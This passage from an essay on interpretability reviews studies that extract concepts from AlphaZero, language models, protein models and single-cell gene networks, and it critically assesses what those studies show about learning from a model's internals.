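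Many of the resulting vectors represented known concepts or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them by requiring that a concept be teachable to another network. For each vector, they found more positions, called prototypes, that satisfied the same condition. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained it on some prototypes and tested it on others.

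Students learned a concept much better from its prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, labelled with AlphaZero's moves. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes achieved what would have taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

Then the researchers filtered for novelty. They tried to reconstruct each vector from k directions typical of AlphaZero's games and from k directions typical of human games, and kept the vector if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 vectors, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

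The novelty score compares games, so an idea could score as novel even if grandmasters understand it but rarely play it, for example because it is too risky against a human opponent. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that any judgement of novelty is partly subjective, since a complex chess idea is usually related to simpler ones that players already know.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The earlier version of the paper, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names the four participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The researchers don't say which results belong to whom. Each player studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of three phases:

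1. The player chose a move in each position.
2. The player saw the same positions again, together with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. The player chose moves in new positions for the same concepts.

The players received no names or descriptions of the concepts, and no labels showing which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Change in percentage points |
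|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 | +21 |

(The published table gives the fourth player's last score as 7 of 15, but the reported gain of 6 points fits 7 of 16.)

All four players improved. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. On average, a player solved 0.85 more puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too low, because eight gains, three ties and two losses that average 0.85 puzzles must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The improvement is probably still statistically significant, but less clearly so than the paper suggests.

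The experiment also lacks a control group of players, unlike the teachability test, in which some students trained on random positions. Without one, the grandmasters' gain could come from easier puzzles in the last phase, although the researchers assigned puzzles to phases at random. The grandmasters could also have learned only that the right move in this experiment is often the surprising one. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it is less likely with top players because they routinely look for surprising moves. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

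For example, in a puzzle for one of the concepts, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move by Black, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakens Black's king, which later allows White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. Without that weakness, the trade would lose the game. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn advance in front of its own king, an idea the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the teaching and two of four new ones afterwards.

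### Learning without a name or a definition

Schut and colleagues could describe this concept only loosely, as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces. They admit that it may not be clear exactly what the two examples have in common. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, they learned it without a definition, because nobody could have given them one.

People learn many words this way. Children learn "dog" from examples long before they can define it. So the experiment is compatible with the premise that people must know a statement's terms, as long as they can know a term without having a name or definition for it.

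The players learned to choose moves, though, which is different from understanding a statement. Someone who finds the right move in two new positions may be unable to say when the plan works and when it fails, in which case nobody else can check what they have learned. Many different concepts could also fit four examples, so the players may have learned a different concept that happens to recommend the same moves.

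The results also vary by concept. The 2023 version describes a concept that involves playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle on this concept before the teaching, but missed its move in a new one afterwards. In the last phase, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so they evidently didn't always trust an idea they recognized.

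The experiment supports a weak version of the claim that concepts come first, because the researchers needed the vector before they could choose the puzzles. But they didn't need to know what the vector meant, where it belonged in a hierarchy or what rules applied to it. Afterwards, they fitted a graph linking the new vectors to human concepts. The concept with the bishop manoeuvre had strong links to "space" and "recapture", so researchers can roughly describe even an unnamed concept by its neighbours in the graph.

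### New words for a model's concepts

Chess puzzles can teach a concept because experts already learn from puzzles. In most other fields, people would need some way to talk about the concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where the same word seems to fit both. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that what the neuron tracks may differ from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has noticed.

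They also show how to add such a word to a language model, which stores an embedding for every word in its vocabulary. They add an embedding for the new word, put the word into ordinary prompts, and train only that embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. Each training example contains a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, and the new word comes to mean whatever makes the preferred response more likely.

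They used this to find out what Gemma, Google's small language model, treats as a good answer. Gemma wrote several responses to each instruction and then scored them. The highest- and lowest-scoring became the preferred and rejected responses for training a new word, "good_M", in the sentence "Give me a response you think is good_M". After training, Gemma scored its own responses an average of 3.8 when asked for "extremely good_M" ones and 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good_M" ones, though the training data had not included the negative form. When asked for an "extremely not good_M" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused to give one, and refusals were often the responses it scored lowest.

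This method teaches the reader about a concept by using its word in sentences, much as a holist would recommend. The reader learns that refusals are bad_M, and that effusive language may be good_M, without starting from a definition. But the gap between 3.8 and 3.2 is modest, and the method doesn't show that Gemma had a single concept of a good answer before this training. Training creates an embedding that steers the model towards certain responses, and that embedding may not match anything the model uses when the word is absent.

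Other experiments in the same paper taught the model human concepts. In one, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding the right number. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. A new word trained to mean "different from the previous answers" made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

One objection to coining new words is that a long description in existing words can express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but reply that it would be like discussing architecture without the word "house". They also point out that having a word for something is not the same as understanding it. A new word only gives people something to ask about. It is useful if the concept behind it is stable, but many sparse autoencoder features change between training runs, so a dictionary of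 new words for them might be out of date after the next run.

### The model as a microscope

If people can learn chess from AlphaZero's activations, they might learn biology or physics from other networks in the same way. This idea is called "microscope AI". *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) describes it as using machine learning as "a way of learning about the world without directly taking actions in it". Researchers would train a network to predict something, study its activations, and then act on what they had learned, instead of building a system that acts on its own knowledge. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, credits the term to Nick Cammarata. Part of the appeal is that Olah considers systems trained to act riskier than systems trained only to predict.

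In a later comment on the post, Daniel Filan proposed the game of go as a test. Go programs had been stronger than any human for years, and players had learned a lot from the moves and winning chances they displayed. But Filan knew of nothing new about go that anyone had learned by looking inside one. Olah had expected such programs to contain useful abstractions that people could grasp with effort.

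The chess experiment is a recent example of a discovery claimed by this route, because the researchers used vectors from inside the network to choose the puzzles. It doesn't show that looking inside was necessary, since the players learned from AlphaZero's lines of play, which anyone with the program could display. Comparing these puzzles with surprising positions chosen without the vectors would show how much the vectors added.

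Biologists have made similar claims about proteins. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on a language model for protein sequences. Many features matched known concepts, such as the sites where a protein binds to other molecules. Simon and Zou also reported that the features could supply annotations missing from protein databases. These annotations are new information about particular proteins, but the concepts they use are mostly old.

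### The model and the world

In July 2026, Posner and colleagues objected that interpretability research "is about interpreting the *model*, not the *world*". They argue that if a network predicts well without having learned the mechanism behind its data, even a perfectly faithful description of the network will not reveal that mechanism. They cite the network that predicted orbits almost perfectly but did not use Newton's law to extend what it had learned. Their other main example comes from cell biology.

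Genes regulate one another, so switching one off changes the activity of others. Geneformer and scGPT are networks trained on gene activity in millions of cells. Biologists hoped to read the regulatory relations from the networks' attention patterns, which determine how strongly a network connects one gene with another. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) compared these connections with the results of experiments that suppressed one gene at a time. Each score in the table is the chance that a method ranks a gene whose activity changed above one whose activity didn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

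| What the prediction uses | Blood cancer cells | Retinal cells |
|---|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention between the two genes | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Correlation between the two genes | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| How much the other gene's activity varies | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The last method is the most accurate, although it ranks genes in the same order whichever gene the biologists suppressed. It works because some genes respond to almost anything, and it contains no information about which gene regulates which. When Kendiukhov combined it with other simple facts about each gene, the score for the cancer cells was 0.895, and adding attention didn't improve it. In those cells, attention also did no better than correlation, which doesn't require a network.

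Kendiukhov also removed attention heads, the units that produce the attention patterns. Removing the 50 heads (of 324) that best matched known regulatory relations had no significant effect on the score, while removing 20 random heads reduced it slightly, from 0.704 to 0.697. He takes this as evidence that no small group of heads contains the regulatory knowledge.

However, 0.704 is the score for attention in layer 13, and removing every head in layer 14 did not change it at all. If the score still came from layer 13, it couldn't have changed, because a later layer can't affect an earlier one. Removing the heads that match known regulation may have had little effect for the same reason, since they are also concentrated in late layers. The comparison with simple predictions is stronger evidence than these removals.

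The attention patterns in early layers do partly match known interactions between proteins. A companion study, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), looked beyond attention at more than 107,000 features in 30 layers of the same two networks. It found plenty of organized biological knowledge but very little about which genes regulate which. Both analyses suggest that the networks learned which genes are active together more than which ones control the others.

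Posner and colleagues conclude that researchers must design training to produce explanations, rather than just extract them afterward. The cell networks and the orbit network support only the narrower conclusion that a network can predict accurately without learning the mechanism, so an investigator may find no mechanism to extract. They don't show that extraction fails when a network has learned the mechanism, and the protein networks suggest that it can succeed. Posner and colleagues acknowledge that no existing system fully carries out their own proposal.

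Inspection was still useful in the failed cases, because it showed that the networks lacked what biologists had hoped to find. But the objection limits what a faithful ontology can offer. If a network has learned something false, an accurate description of what it learned explains the network's behaviour but misleads anyone who takes that description as true of the world.

This problem is unusually easy to handle in chess. AlphaZero trained under the rules of the game, so the positions it saw are part of the world it learned about, and anyone can test one of its plans by playing it out. But a cell network learns from measurements of cells, and different mechanisms could produce the same measurements. To check a regulatory rule taken from such a network, a biologist has to suppress the gene and measure what happens.
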